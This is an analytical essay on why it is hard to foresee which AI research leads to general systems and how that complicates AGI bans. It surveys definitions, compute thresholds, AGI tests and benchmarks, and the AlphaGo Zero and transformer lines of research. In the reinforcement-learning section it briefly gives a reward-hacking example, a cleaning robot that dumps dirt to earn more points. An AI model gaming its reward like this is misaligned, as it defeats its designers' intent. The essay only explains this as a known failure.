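# Why it is hard to tell in advance which AI developments will lead to general systems, and what this means for bans

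## What has to be identified, and why a ban depends on it

The term artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that vary widely in the range of tasks they can do. Narrow AI performs well in one domain or on one kind of task, such as looking for tumours in mammograms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

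Some researchers and legislators want to ban the development of AGI or ASI, either permanently or until someone shows how to make such systems safe. Hardly any of them want to ban narrow systems such as programs that read mammograms. A ban must therefore define which work it covers, in terms that a laboratory can apply to its own plans and an inspector can check, preferably before the dangerous system exists. This is difficult because some lines of AI research have stayed within their original domain, while others have led to systems that reason and act across many.

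These proposals mostly stem from the worry that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. A system is alignment-relevant if it is general and autonomous enough that pursuing such goals could cause serious harm. A system's "goals" here are the results its behaviour tends towards in many different circumstances, and the word implies nothing about an inner life. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) thought the programs of his day raised no serious moral question of their own, because they lacked autonomy and people operated them. If someone used a program to do something immoral, a human was to blame for setting it up. He expected AGI to change this.

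### Training, compute and reinforcement learning

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters have random values and the model's output is useless. The training software gives the model an example and uses a formula, called the loss, to measure how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. One step is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. The software repeats this step an enormous number of times.

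For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Programmers do not write instructions for translating, adding or planning. The model's abilities come from the adjustment of its parameters during training, and its developers discover many of them by testing the model. Someone inspecting a project in advance may not be able to tell from the training code how capable the model will be, because the code for a weak model and a strong one can be nearly the same.

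Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Engineers can calculate this before training starts, which makes it attractive to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can do completely different things if one learned from protein sequences and the other from internet text.

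Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so RL suits problems where nobody knows it. However, the scoring rule can reward behavior the designers don't want. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Engineers use RL both to run cooling plants and to train language models for long tasks, so a project's use of RL is weak evidence of whether it will lead to a general system.

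### Generality, direction and danger

Arguments about bans often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a given system is general, whether continuing a line of research will produce general systems, and whether such a system would be dangerous. Testers can examine an existing system for generality, even if they disagree about the test. Predicting where research will lead means forecasting systems that nobody has built. Judging danger requires further facts, such as what the system can act on, who monitors it, and what its training actually rewarded.

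Whether a system is general, whether it is dangerous, and whether the research behind it is leading to general systems are separate questions, and their answers can differ. A program that designs toxic molecules may be narrow and very dangerous, though the danger comes almost entirely from its users rather than its goals. A system that could answer questions in every subject but could not act without a person's approval would be general, but much less worrying than the same system with a bank account and a week without supervision. A line of research may also be leading to general systems while every system it has produced so far is narrow. In that case, even a perfectly accurate test of generality would find only narrow systems until the first general one had been built.

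Enforcing a ban on *possessing* or *deploying* AGI only requires judging whether an existing system is AGI. A ban on *development* requires predicting which work will lead to AGI, because its advocates believe it may be too late to act once the system exists. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expected that, without effective regulation, a messy series of incremental improvements would progressively blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. If he is right, regulators will have a harder task than if general systems arrived in one recognisable step, because they will see a long run of product releases, each slightly more versatile than the last.

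### An early case against drawing the line

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave one of the clearest early statements of this difficulty in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, where they argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They considered separately the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes the public and policy makers see useful human-level AGI as a clear near-term prospect.

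After such a moment, they argued, the value of AGI would be so obvious that some countries would press on even if others banned it. Negotiations would move more slowly than the technology. A secret AGI programme would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear test, which other states can pick up from a distance. A widely broken ban might even be worse than none, since the work would shift from cooperating countries to ones less interested in safety.

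A ban on early AGI technology would first face a problem of definition. The technology would be useful in the way that narrow AI already was, and a government would have to suppress one without suppressing the other. Goertzel and Pitt found it absurd to imagine Washington forcing search engines back to the AltaVista of 1997 because newer ones contained language processing that might be a step towards AGI. They also asked who would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved linear regression with a better learning algorithm, and whether anyone would seriously cap the IQ of video-game characters.

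They then considered the objection that all of these are narrow AI, and that banning autonomous systems with motives of their own is another matter. Their reply, which later writers took up, was to ask "at precisely what level of intelligence would you propose to ban" a conversational search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. They believed there was a clear conceptual difference between narrow AI and AGI, but they had no rigorous test to separate narrow systems from "proto-AGI", meaning partial but dramatic progress towards the human level. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on one either. OpenCog, the open-source project on which they worked, illustrated the difficulty. It aimed explicitly at AGI, but its learning modules also served as narrow AI, and the team had developed some of them largely for that purpose, so an inspector could correctly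 have classified those modules as either.

Goertzel and Pitt had an interest in the conclusion, since they were building AGI and the last of their nine recommendations was to develop it sooner rather than later. Their forecast could also be wrong even if their point about definitions is right, because legislators may try to ban something they cannot define well, as the British and American bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence suggest. The point about definitions has held up better. Companies now build search interfaces and call-centre chatbots on top of general-purpose language models, so an inspector can learn even less about the underlying system from a product's label than in 2012.

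Still, the lack of a rigorous test for proto-AGI does not prove that no workable legal line exists. Legislators set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers without supposing that a driver becomes dangerous at exactly that concentration. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because blood alcohol is easy to measure and rises with the danger. A ban on AGI development would need a measurable quantity that tracks dangerous generality roughly as blood alcohol tracks bad driving. Goertzel and Pitt partly concede this when they discuss nuclear power, which governments did manage to slow down. One reason they give is that everyone knew very clearly what the restrictions covered.

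Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who surveyed the proposed responses to AGI risk a few years later, accepted much of this but did not draw the same conclusion. In discussing mass surveillance as a means of enforcement, they observed that even a state that watched everything would have no clear way to define what counts as dangerous AGI. They saw a related problem in proposals to speed up safe research and slow dangerous research, since nobody knows which kind of progress belongs in which group. Better communication networks, for instance, might make an AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach, or might be better able to withstand it.

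Several of the proposals in their survey try to make up for the missing definition by having a panel decide. Posner suggested a federal board that would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid those posing undue risk. Wilson suggested a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate or suspend it. A panel can weigh details that no statute could list, but it would still have to forecast where a research programme will lead, and its members would know no more about that than the people who failed to write the definition.

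On balance, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, though they admitted that its most effective form was unclear. Governments had brought many technologies under international regulation despite similar difficulties, and an arms race over AGI seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They listed regulation among the short-term responses that deserved further study. They also reviewed proposals to ban AGI outright, but left a ban off that list. They doubted that rules on AI applications would carry over to basic research. Their response to writers who thought AGI would be easy to build in secret now looks prescient. They noted that research at the technical frontier tends to need large investments, which inspectors might plausibly detect.

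### Rules about techniques and rules about outcomes

A drafter who wants to avoid the bare word "AGI" can write a technique-based rule or an outcome-based rule. A technique-based rule prohibits particular methods, inputs or research topics, such as reinforcement learning or training runs above a certain number of FLOP. An outcome-based rule defines what is prohibited by what a system can do or the harm it could cause.

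Either kind can fail in two ways. A false positive is a rule catching a harmless development, and a false negative is a rule missing a dangerous one. A single law can produce both. Suppose a parliament, alarmed by systems that learn from reward, bans training software by RL. The ban would produce a false positive if it stopped a water company from using RL to teach a controller to run its pumps on less electricity, since the controller can only change pump speeds. It would produce a false negative if a laboratory, without using RL, trained a model to copy millions of recordings of people doing office work and ended up with an agent that could plan and carry out most of an office's work unsupervised. The ban would not cover that agent.

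A real draft law came close to the problem in the pump controller example. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined an AI system partly by the techniques used to build it. An annex listed those techniques, including reinforcement learning, and according to Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) it covered almost every one then known. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), AI teachers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany objected that the list also included statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods, and so would turn almost all existing and future software into "AI". The Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 no longer relied on the list. The draft reserved its heavy duties for particular uses, so the broad definition would have been more a nuisance than a calamity. A ban could not have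 used the same definition, because everything it covered would have been illegal.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives the legal terms for these two errors. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Schuett argues that over-inclusive rules violate the principle of proportionality, which binds the European Union by treaty, and that under-inclusive rules violate the principle of effectiveness. He adds that a definition must be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Precision matters especially for a ban. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", and a researcher whose project may or may not be proto-AGI would have to guess whether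 a ban covered it.

The number of false positives a ban would produce depends heavily on how rare the dangerous projects are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 AI projects would lead to alignment-relevant systems, and that a screening rule is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of project. These figures are made up, and the accuracy is generous. The rule would stop nine or ten of the dangerous projects and about 500 harmless ones. Someone who thinks that a single missed project could end in human extinction may accept this. Goertzel and Pitt, who regarded narrow AI as nearly always harmless and used in almost the whole economy, plainly would not. Much of the disagreement over bans is about how bad each kind of error is compared with the other, and would remain even if everybody agreed on the error rates.

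Schuett wants policy makers to drop the term "AI" from the scope of their rules and instead name the main causes of the risk they want to address. These may be technical approaches, applications or capabilities, such as reinforcement learning, facial recognition and the ability to act physically on the environment. A ban on general systems could target an approach or a capability. An inspector can apply a rule about an approach before training begins, because the developer's plans specify the method and the compute, but the rule is only as good as its drafters' forecast of where the approach leads. A rule about a capability needs no such forecast and targets what people fear. However, nobody can observe a capability in a model that does not yet exist, and a developer may exceed the limit unintentionally. Such a rule also needs a test that officials can carry out and courts can accept. Schuett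 points out that courts could not stage a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, every time they had to decide whether a system counts as AI.

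## Attempts to write a test for general intelligence

The workshop of AGI experts that Goertzel and Pitt cited met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. The group, which included Goertzel, wanted a road map more than a test, with milestones that research groups with incompatible theories could all use to compare their work.

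The group agreed on a goal, which they took from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. They wanted a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. It should not need a programmer's help with each new task, which ruled out IBM's Watson. Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but engineers would have had to reprogram much of it before it could work in a call centre. The group also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and described seven scenarios in which a system could show them.

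In the video-game scenario, the system gets only the picture, sound, score and a controller, and has to learn games that its developers have never seen. In the coffee scenario, a robot must arrive at a stranger's door, explain itself, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. This scenario comes from a doubt that Steve Wozniak of Apple voiced in an interview.

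The group could not produce a measure of how far along a system was. They suggested that doing well on tasks from half of the 14 areas, in several scenarios, would justify claiming very substantial progress, and that 90 per cent would justify claiming to be almost there. But this was a qualitative judgement, and they saw no obvious way to make it precise. A long list of tasks might also be passed by what they called a "big switch statement", a program that recognises which task it faces and passes it to one of many specialised programs. They replied, in part, that many of the tasks involve learning, so the specialised programs would have to learn too.

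The workshop participants declined to put the competencies in order, because research groups pursued them in different sequences. Deep-learning researchers often expected a system to see and move before it could use language, while those who worked with logic began with language and inference. An inspector therefore could not treat any one ability as a sign that a project was halfway to general intelligence. The workshop also left to individual research groups a difficulty raised by two other researchers, Laird and Wray: a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may prove impossible to extend to the rest. A ban on development would need an answer to almost exactly the same question, whether a given design can be extended to general intelligence.

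### Why partial progress is harder to recognise

It is easier to think of tests for a finished general system than for progress towards one. *What is AGI?* (2013), a primer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the coffee test and two others that it describes as more demanding. In one, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes and gets its degree. In the other, a machine does the jobs that people do. Researchers argue about which test is best, but few would deny that a machine that passed all of them was general. Goertzel (2008) remarked that it was not so hard to tell when someone had achieved human-level AGI, but that judging incremental progress was much subtler.

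*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) bases its explanation on "cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that general intelligence comes from several components working together, each of which achieves little without the others. If human-level AGI needs ten components, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might do hardly anything. Suppose also that, for any single task, somebody can build a simpler program that beats the six-component system. Then whichever task an examiner chooses, the results will wrongly suggest that a narrow program is closer to general intelligence. Goertzel and Wigmore expected simpler programs to win partly because they had found, in OpenCog, that a component took more work to build if it had to cooperate closely with others.

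They acknowledged that they had proved nothing. The argument was also convenient for them, because they were running an AGI project and it implied that a lack of impressive intermediate results need not count against one. Later events don't fit the argument well. If today's language models are on the way to AGI, then partial progress towards generality has been quite visible, because earlier models did many tasks passably well.

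A weaker version of their point, that nobody knows in advance which tests a narrow system can pass, has held up better. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, thought the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Yet Goertzel and Wigmore had listed the same test among those that many AGI researchers would expect someone to "game". They thought the only way to find out whether anyone could was to have a lot of people try really hard for a long time. In his 2014 survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel still called measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic".

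### Three later definitions

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* contrasts his remark with attempts to be more specific. In one of these, *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold with a grid. One axis grades performance against people who have the relevant skill, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They then placed the systems of 2023 in the grid.

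| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Humans doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a language program of about 1970 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
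| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The grid shows how a chess program can be far better than any person and still be nowhere near AGI. It also lets a legislator choose a cell, such as "expert and general", instead of arguing about what "AGI" means. But a general system must reach the required percentile on *most* tasks to qualify for a level, and Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, so two examiners could put the same model in different rows. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* raises the same problem with any definition that compares AI with people, since someone has to decide which tasks count and which people to compare it with.

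*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognitive ability into ten domains based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The domains are worth 10 per cent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something in one session and remember it in a later one.

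The equal weights are a choice, and the total depends heavily on them. Write the total as S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the fraction of the marks a system gets in domain i and wᵢ is that domain's weight. GPT-5's ten fractions add up to 5.7, so ten weights of 10 per cent give 57. Suppose a committee thinks an agent must be able to learn on the job, and gives memory storage 30 per cent. The other nine domains share the remaining 70, or about 7.8 each, and GPT-5's total falls to 44. Another committee, more interested in office work, gives mathematics 25 per cent and reading and writing 25 per cent. The remaining eight domains get 6.25 each, and the total rises to 73. If the law bans anything above 60, the two committees disagree about whether GPT-5 is legal, even though they accept the same test results.

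Goertzel had expected something like this. When another researcher proposed a compound test made of many tasks, in the discussion below his post with Wigmore, he answered that different systems would come out ahead depending on the weighting. No weighting would put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. But the weighting does affect how close each system appears to be to general intelligence, and a legal threshold depends on that. Someone who believed strongly in cognitive synergy would multiply the fractions instead of adding them, and GPT-5 would then score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly grant the point when they warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

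Goertzel raised another objection in the same discussion, which applies to any test borrowed from human psychology. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to be good at many other useful things, so an analogy test tells us a lot about a person. The programs that solved analogies in 2011 could do nothing else useful. A theory built on the correlations among human abilities may therefore group an AI system's abilities wrongly. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a framework published in 2026, avoids the weighting problem by reporting where a system falls in the range of human performance on each ability, using unpublished test questions and a representative sample of adults. The resulting profile is less misleading than a total, but a court would still have to decide from it whether the system is general.

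Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building AGI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) starts from what would make a system dangerous. He objects to the term "human level" because people differ enormously at any given task, and an AI system will be far above them at some tasks and well below at others. As an example of how loosely companies use the term "AGI", he says that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

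Aguirre defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy means acting without a person's supervision, generality means breadth of scope and the ability to adapt, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. A Go program can play at a superhuman level without help, but it lacks generality because it does nothing else. A chat assistant may answer well on almost any subject, but it lacks autonomy if it then waits for its next instruction. In early 2025 Aguirre thought that only humans combined all three at a high level. By full AGI he means a system that combines them at or above the level of top experts in essentially every cognitive task, which no single person could do.

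For a ban, Aguirre's definition has a clear advantage over the other two because it also identifies what may stay legal. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", systems that can be very capable but stay under human control and outside the overlap of his three properties. Those properties also come close to what makes a system alignment-relevant. Morris and colleagues graded autonomy on a separate scale, as a decision about how people use a system. This is partly justified, because autonomy is easy to add. Aguirre observed that a "wrapper", ordinary software around a language model, can turn it into an agent, and he gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level agency would come from combining existing methods. A model could therefore enter the forbidden overlap on a customer's computer months after an inspector had approved it. Aguirre also sets no numerical limits on the three properties, so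 a drafter who adopted them would still have to say how much autonomy is too much.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tests that are manageable for people but hard for AI systems. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how efficiently the player does this compared with people. The task closely resembles the video-game scenario from Knoxville. Humans solve all the games, while the best frontier model in the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

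That gap closed within six months. On July 24 the foundation reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) it reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, because the harnesses differed.

A harness is the program that connects a model to a task. A language model can only take in text or images and produce text, so the harness shows it the state of the game, reads the move out of its reply, makes the move, and sends back the result. The harness also determines what the model sees of the game so far. A model can take in only a limited amount at a time, and the record of a long game may exceed that limit, so the harness has to drop, shorten or store some of it. If it drops the move that showed what a lever does, the model may have to find that out again.

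Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the foundation regards this as the figure to compare with other models' scores. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use context-management features designed by its developer, in this case OpenAI. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

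The figure from the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model is tested under the same conditions. To find out what a model could do in the world, it is better to use the best harness anyone has, because customers will run it that way. Regulators need to know what a model could do in the world, so the higher figure matters more for a ban. But this means nobody can determine whether a model is over the ban's threshold by testing the model alone, since a better harness may appear next year and push an approved model over the threshold without any retraining.

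The test also fared as Goertzel and Wigmore would have predicted in at least one respect. While every frontier model was failing it almost completely, the failures looked like good evidence that the models lacked something important. Once a model passed, the foundation did not treat the result as proof of AGI. The test still has some use, since a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is evidence of a real change in what models can do. But the foundation's response suggests that a law that used ARC-AGI-3 to define AGI would, by September, have banned a system that the test's makers declined to call AGI.

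### Whether anyone will recognise the moment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, predicted disputes of this sort in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back around others because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people can leave without embarrassment when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

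Yudkowsky argues that there will be many signs that AGI is coming, but none clear enough to make people agree that it is. One reason is that even the people closest to an invention misjudge whether or when it will work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Other scientists knew less, so they were in a worse position to judge.

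Milestones are also hard to interpret because researchers are unsure how much intelligence each task takes. The impressive tasks that AI masters first will tend to be those whose difficulty researchers most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a computer could play chess without general methods. After every milestone, a sceptic can say that the task did not require general methods, and will sometimes be right. Yudkowsky concludes that no sign short of a running AGI will persuade everyone. He once asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers.

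One reply is that people don't need one unmistakable event if they can measure a trend. Aguirre argues that AGI is near partly from such trends, including the regular gains that companies get from more training compute and the rise in scores on a test of graduate-level science from close to random guessing to expert level in about two years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter success rate, put the doubling time at about four months. Both rates are fast enough to plan around, and people can measure them without agreeing on what AGI is.

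Measured trends answer part of Yudkowsky's argument. He thought that forecasts in 2017 came only from researchers' sense of how hard their own work was, not from a model, and a measured trend is plainly better than that. But a trend needs enough data points, and the test has to be able to measure the most capable systems. In May, METR said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the best models were already reaching. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from near zero to near saturation on one harness before the test had produced more than a handful of data points. Someone who accepts the trends may also still deny that long tasks or strange games have much to do with general intelligence.

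Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms suggests a better answer than the one he gives. If an alarm works because everybody recognises it, rather than because it is accurate, a government can create one by declaring in advance that a certain score on a certain test, with the best available harness, triggers a halt. As with the blood-alcohol limit, agreeing on what to do when the score is reached would matter more than agreeing on what the score means. The rule would have to survive lobbying from companies about to reach that score, though, and Yudkowsky probably would not have expected it to, since he thought institutions would keep making the mistakes they were already making.

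### Applying a definition before training

A tripwire of this kind, like the definitions, can only be applied once there is a system to test. Morris and colleagues judge, on principle, what a system can do and ignore how it works. This is sensible for comparing finished systems, but an inspector can't apply it to a plan. Hendrycks and colleagues need a system's answers to mark, and Google needs its performance to compare with that of a sample of adults.

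Aguirre's definition is a little easier to apply in advance. A developer's plans may reveal whether the product will act without supervision, and the training data give some idea of its breadth, but its intelligence remains hard to foresee. He also suggests describing narrow AI as AI whose scope is as predictable as that of ordinary software. A chess program may make unexpected moves, but it will only play chess. General-purpose systems such as GPT-4 lack this predictability.

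An official could apply this test before training starts. The developer would have to state what the system will be able to do and give grounds for believing that it will do nothing else. A company building a model to predict protein structures could probably do this, but a company training a large language model could not, and that failure would show that the project was not narrow. The test would produce many false positives, because small and harmless language models would also fail it. That might be tolerable if the test were used to choose which projects to examine more closely, but it would be hard to accept in a ban.

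Aguirre proposes using hard caps on compute, rather than his definition of AGI, to stop AGI before it exists. He uses the definition, which is the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, mainly to decide who should face strict liability for harm. European regulators also fall back on training compute to decide which models count as general-purpose.

A law could also require testing during training, after the plan is made but before the system is finished. Engineers save copies of a model at intervals, and the law could require them to test each copy and stop training when one crosses the line. The developer would then have a model over the limit, but with luck only slightly. How much protection this gives depends on whether abilities grow steadily between one copy and the next or appear all at once.

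## Game playing and language modelling: which line of research became general

Two lines of research from 2017 give some idea of how hard it is to forecast which work will lead to general systems. In June, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that they tested mainly on translation. In October and December, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published programs that taught themselves to play board games at a superhuman level. The game programs made headlines and used far more compute than the transformer, but they only ever played games. The transformer became the basis of most of the general-purpose models that legislators now worry about.

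### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Programmers had built strong chess programs by writing expert knowledge into rules for judging a position, but, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules that worked for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, overcame this problem partly by learning to copy human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, given only the rules of the game.

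*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a number, v, that estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates highly or that earlier simulations have seldom tried, until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program counts how often the simulations took each move and turns the counts into a second list of probabilities, π. These usually favour stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked ahead.

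The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gave a player v = 0.2 and that player won, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's, and the third discourages very large parameters. The adjusted network guides a better search, which gives it better moves to learn from.

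After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. During the same run it began choosing previously unknown variants of the standard corner sequences over the known ones. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. DeepMind later trained a larger version for 40 days, on 29 million games.

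In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The new version, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after four hours of training, and after the full run it lost none of 100 games to Stockfish. Success was uncertain in advance because the network design suited Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board, better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on where it stands.

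### Why the programs stayed on the board

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. "General" here means able to learn several board games, and even that describes the training method better than any program it produced. DeepMind used the same code and most of the same settings for three games, but it trained a separate AlphaZero for each from random parameters, so nothing learned in one game helped with another. The chess version takes in an encoding of chess pieces and can output only chess moves, not Go moves or sentences.

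DeepMind also couldn't have simply applied the method to office work. AlphaZero needs exact rules to work out what would follow from a move without making it. It also needs games that finish quickly, indisputable results, and an opponent of the right strength, which it gets by playing itself. There are no exact rules for how a customer will answer an email, and a company can't conduct 4.9 million negotiations in three days to learn how people respond.

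People argued at the time about what AlphaGo Zero implied for more general systems. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought it suggested that reinforcement learning could do much better than methods that rely on human expertise. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky took it as support for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a simple design could quickly pull ahead on its own. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, though he added that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

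AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's mind. He regarded it as another simple tool with superhuman abilities, like the programs computers already used to sort lists. He thought broad competence would still require complicated combinations of many tools.

Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to right about design, since one fairly simple architecture now handles a very wide range of tasks. But language models became so broad by learning from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero was striking because it needed no human examples. Someone who took the main lesson of 2017 to be that AI could do without human data would have looked for general systems in the wrong place. Neither man's post mentions the transformer, which had been made public four months earlier.

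### What the transformer changed

Most of the best translation programs before 2017 used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers that summarises everything so far, and it uses that list to process the next word. Information about the first word can therefore be lost in the many updates before the network reaches the fiftieth word. The network also cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, which wastes chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once.

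Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, adds a pattern that marks the token's position, and calculates three further lists from the result: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the key of every token in the sentence by multiplying the two lists together number by number and adding up the products. A high score means that the other token is relevant. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new representation is the average of all the values under those weights. For a whole sentence at once, this is

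Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Suppose the network is processing "it" in "the van hit the wall because it skidded". If "van" scores 2 and "wall" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the van. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries and keys until the scores are useful, so nobody has to program them. Each layer of the transformer does this weighting eight times in parallel, with different parameters, and the transformer stacks six layers.

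Any two words are now one step apart, and the chips can process the whole sentence together. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length, so a sentence of 50 tokens needs 2,500 comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues also hid all later words from each position in the half of the network that writes the translation. This meant that during training the network could predict every word of a sentence at the same time without having access to the answers.

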